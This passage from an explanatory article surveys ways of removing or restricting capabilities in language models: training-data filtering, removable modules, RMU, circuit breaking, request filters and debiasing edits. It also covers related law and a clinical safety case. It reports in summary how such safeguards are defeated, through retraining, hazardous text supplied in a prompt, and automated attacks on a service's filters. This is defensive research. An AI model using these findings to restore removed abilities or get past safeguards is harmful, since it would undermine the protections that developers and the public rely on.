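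The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the best edits to finished models had withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activations on harmful text.

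However, a filtered model can still use hazardous knowledge provided in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the hazardous questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods protect against different attacks. No model withstood an attack that combined retraining with such passages.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and planned to release with public weights by 4 November. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training texts and the reinforcement learning exercises. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says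 it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the previous model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between versions. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than specialised biology because it draws heavily on general programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve.

Filtering also requires the developer to choose the target before training. If an evaluation later reveals another dangerous ability, the developer has to train a new model or use a different method. The filter makes mistakes, too. One setting caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

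### Training a part to be removable

That precision figure comes from *Beyond Data Filtering*, in which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the harm from such mistakes. They built on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced a way to confine a capability to chosen parts of a network during training, so that the developer can delete those parts afterwards. The developer doesn't have to search for a circuit, having decided in advance where the capability will go.

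Shilov and colleagues reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved weights change:

$$\nabla_\theta = \left(\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}},\; 0\right)$$

Training sets the reserved weights to zero on text labelled as harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can update all the weights. In the experiments, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changed the reserved weights, because they already specialised in it. A hazardous document that the labelling misses therefore does less damage than it would with data filtering.

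Researchers used this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, the same number as a model whose training data had been strictly filtered. A model edited with RMU needed only 13 million. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

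Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small removable module to each layer for each sensitive subject. One training run can then produce a model with virology for a vaccine laboratory and one without it for the public. They measure the capability left after removal as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. With half of the training data unlabelled, this share was 0.60 for the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions.

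Both methods have to start with a new model, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished models that contain many small MLPs, called experts. The developer first copies the eight experts in each layer that the model uses most on hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, and training on ordinary text changes only the originals. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light RMU edit to the remaining model.

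In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, and on general knowledge from 82.4% to 77.2%. A further 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the biology score to 42.8%. The same fine-tuning raised the biology score of a model edited with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%.

This comparison is weak evidence about published weights. Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that the copies could absorb any relearned biology. Anyone who downloads the public version wouldn't have the copies, so their retraining would change the experts that remain. Deleting the copies also accounted for only part of the removal. In another model, Intern-S2, it lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU edit brought it down to 29.6%.

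### Safeguards around the model

If people can use a model only through a service, filtering requests and answers is a strong alternative to editing the model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such filters cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the cost of running the model by about 24% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The table compares the options, but the results come from different tests and can't be used to rank them.

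| Safeguard | When to choose the target | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Before training | Resisted 300 million tokens of retraining | The user can supply the knowledge |
| Removable parts | Usually before training | 92 million tokens to relearn biology | Little testing on large, finished products |
| Filters on requests and answers | Any time | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Downloaders can run the model without them |
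| Anti-bias instruction | Any time | Hiring gaps of up to 12 points remained | Results vary with the prompt |
| Affine edit against bias | After training | Hiring gaps fell below 2.5 points | Needs access to the activations |
| RMU | After training | 13 million tokens to relearn biology | Brief retraining restores much of the ability |

The options at the top of the table have better evidence than RMU for dangerous knowledge. For hiring bias, the affine edit has better evidence than those options, because a filter can't detect a biased score and instructions failed in realistic prompts.

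### What the law would ask for

The EU AI Act classes AI for recruitment, AI for emergency patient triage and AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. They must also achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

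The Act doesn't require or forbid any particular edit. A provider would need results for the edited system, including accuracy for each affected group, and a record of how it made the edit. It would still have to examine the data, even if the bias score were low. A hospital that edits a system it has bought should check whether the edit counts as a substantial modification, because the hospital could then take on the provider's duties.

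In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The plan has to describe each change, how the maker will develop and test it, and its risks. A maker could, for example, plan to refit a debiasing direction after each update, with fixed limits on missed diagnoses. Switching off a newly discovered circuit would probably fall outside that plan. These rules don't cover every clinical model, because some software that supports clinicians' decisions doesn't count as a device.

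US discrimination law applies to hiring whether or not an employer uses AI. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for treating people differently because of race or sex, and also for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without a sufficient business justification. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices, but it did not change the statute, and applicants can still sue. Since July 2023, New York City has also enforced a rule that requires an independent bias audit every year for employers who use the automated hiring tools it covers.

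As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The screening model imagined earlier, which invited 62% of applicants with male names and 54% with female names, has a ratio of 0.87 and would pass. But with 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of at least 8 points would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. An employer should therefore report the difference and its uncertainty as well as the ratio.

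Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different pass marks on the basis of race or sex. An affine edit applies the same formula to every applicant and doesn't require information about their group, so it is probably easier to defend than a separate pass mark. Employers should still get legal advice, because the edit is meant to change how the model responds to group membership.

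Past hiring records may not be enough to show that an edit has removed a bias. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large study in which researchers had sent fictitious CVs to real employers to measure age discrimination. Common corrections that equalise hiring rates in the training data made a hiring model appear fair by the usual measures, but proper measurement with the fictitious-CV data revealed a remaining disparity of about 10%. The study corrected training data rather than editing circuits, but an edit tested only on an employer's past decisions could hide a disparity in the same way.

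### When to repeat the search

A legal file or safety test describes the model at one point in time, but developers often train models further. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what this does to circuits. Four of the researchers had also developed CLUE, the method described earlier that locates conflicts between circuits.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic, judging sentiment and choosing a pronoun to match a name. They traced each task's circuit at many points during training and measured how far it had moved from the original. If $I_{ij}$ is the effect on the output of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the distance before scaling is

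$$D = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}} \right|$$

Suppose three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards. The total effect is still 1.0, so the model may do the task equally well, but the distance between the two sets of effects is 0.8. An engineer who switched off the first connection because it used to matter most would now remove much less of the behaviour.

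The circuits moved in every task, even when the researchers used only examples the model already answered correctly. Attention components generally moved more than MLP components. In Mistral's arithmetic circuit, the scaled distances were 1.67 for attention and 0.67 for the MLPs. The pronoun task was an exception, with 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for the MLPs, so an engineer can't assume that a gender circuit in the MLPs will stay where it was.

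The researchers also tested whether the original circuit could be used to choose which parts of the model to train. They updated 800 weight matrices from the circuit, 800 chosen at random, or the whole model. On arithmetic, both restricted updates worked better than training the whole model, but the circuit's matrices had no clear advantage over the random ones. A circuit traced after a full round of fine-tuning was a better guide, but finding it requires training the model once beforehand.

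In a test of unlearning hazardous biology, editing only the located parts left accuracy at 26.4%, compared with 28.4% for random parts and 31.5% for the whole model. Chen and colleagues suggest that localisation helps more with factual knowledge because such knowledge depends mainly on MLPs, which move less, but the advantage over random parts was only 2 points here.

These experiments show that a search done before further training can point to the wrong parts afterward, though none of them switched off a circuit and then checked whether the edit still worked after more training. An engineer should therefore repeat the search after any further training, even if the model's accuracy on the task hasn't changed. A new prompt or answer format also requires new bias tests, and a new search if the model fails them. Moving the same weights to another server doesn't require a new search, but changing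 their precision requires new tests.

For an affine edit, repeating the search can just mean running the labelled texts through the updated model and fitting new directions. Tracing a whole circuit again takes much more work. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own notes should therefore do so before editing it. After the edit, it should also repeat the damage tests, because a component that was safe to remove may have taken on another function during fine-tuning.

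### A safety argument for a clinical model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read notes from its emergency department and rate each patient as urgent or not urgent. The unedited model sometimes changes its rating when only the patient's recorded ethnicity changes. An engineer makes an affine edit, and the hospital has to decide whether it can use the edited model.

The main claim should be specific enough to test: "In this department, changing only the recorded ethnicity changes the rating in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases." To test it, the hospital makes two versions of each patient's notes and compares the ratings. If the true rate of changes is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. The hospital can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time:

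$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The upper bound is 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 clean pairs and 1 in 100 with 300. A single changed rating raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the hospital would need roughly 47,000 pairs in total to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. It should fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the bound unreliable.

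The bound applies to patients like those in the test. If only 1,500 of the 30,000 pairs involve children, finding no changed ratings among them gives a bound of 1 in 500 for children. Ten rewordings of one patient's notes don't count as ten independent trials. Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 allows up to ten changed ratings a year in a department with 100,000 visits.

The hospital also has to show that the edited model still recognises emergencies, since a model that rated everyone as urgent would pass the ethnicity test. The full argument might look like this:

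| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ethnicity rarely changes the rating | 30,000 matched pairs from different patients, with no changes | Language, address or medical history may still reveal ethnicity |
| The edit doesn't hide emergencies | Ratings before and after the edit, compared with final diagnoses | Rare conditions provide few cases |
| The results apply to the model in use | Tests on the exact version and software that the hospital runs | New note templates or groups of patients |
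| Staff can catch a wrong rating | Nurses assess patients before seeing the model's rating | Staff may start to defer to the model |

Evidence for the first claim may be hard to get. In the clinical study described earlier, switching off race features barely changed decisions about existing patients. If the affine edit did no better, the hospital would find changed ratings long before it reached 30,000 pairs. It should then reject the claim rather than look for a weaker test that the model can pass.

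If all the evidence is good, the hospital could reasonably let the model move patients up a queue that nurses also check. That evidence wouldn't justify letting it send patients home, because a single missed emergency could be fatal and the tests contain few examples of each rare condition. The hospital should also ask whether the nurses' own assessments would still protect patients if the edit suddenly stopped working. If patients would be harmed before anyone noticed, the deployment depends too heavily on the edit.

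### One layer or a distraction

An edit can be useful as one layer among several because different safeguards can fail in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues found, for example, that circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using hazardous passages in a prompt. But adding layers helps less when one attack defeats them all. Suppose an edit blocks 80% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% (invented figures). If their failures are independent, 2% get through. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the edit, 10% get through, the same as with the filter alone.

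The case against is that an edit takes time and money that a developer could spend on stronger safeguards, and a good score after the edit can make an unsafe release look acceptable. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". They think training with removable parts could make deletion more practical, but they also plan to keep improving edits to finished models. In their view, open models aren't yet capable enough for removal from the weights to be critical, so there is still time to develop better methods.

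An employer that runs its own screening model has good reason to add an affine edit, because the edit can reduce a bias that instructions leave in place, and the employer can keep checking the results. A developer about to publish the weights of a model with hazardous knowledge has much less reason to count an edit as a safeguard, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it and run it without filters. If the release would be too dangerous without the edit, the developer should keep the weights private or train a model without that knowledge.
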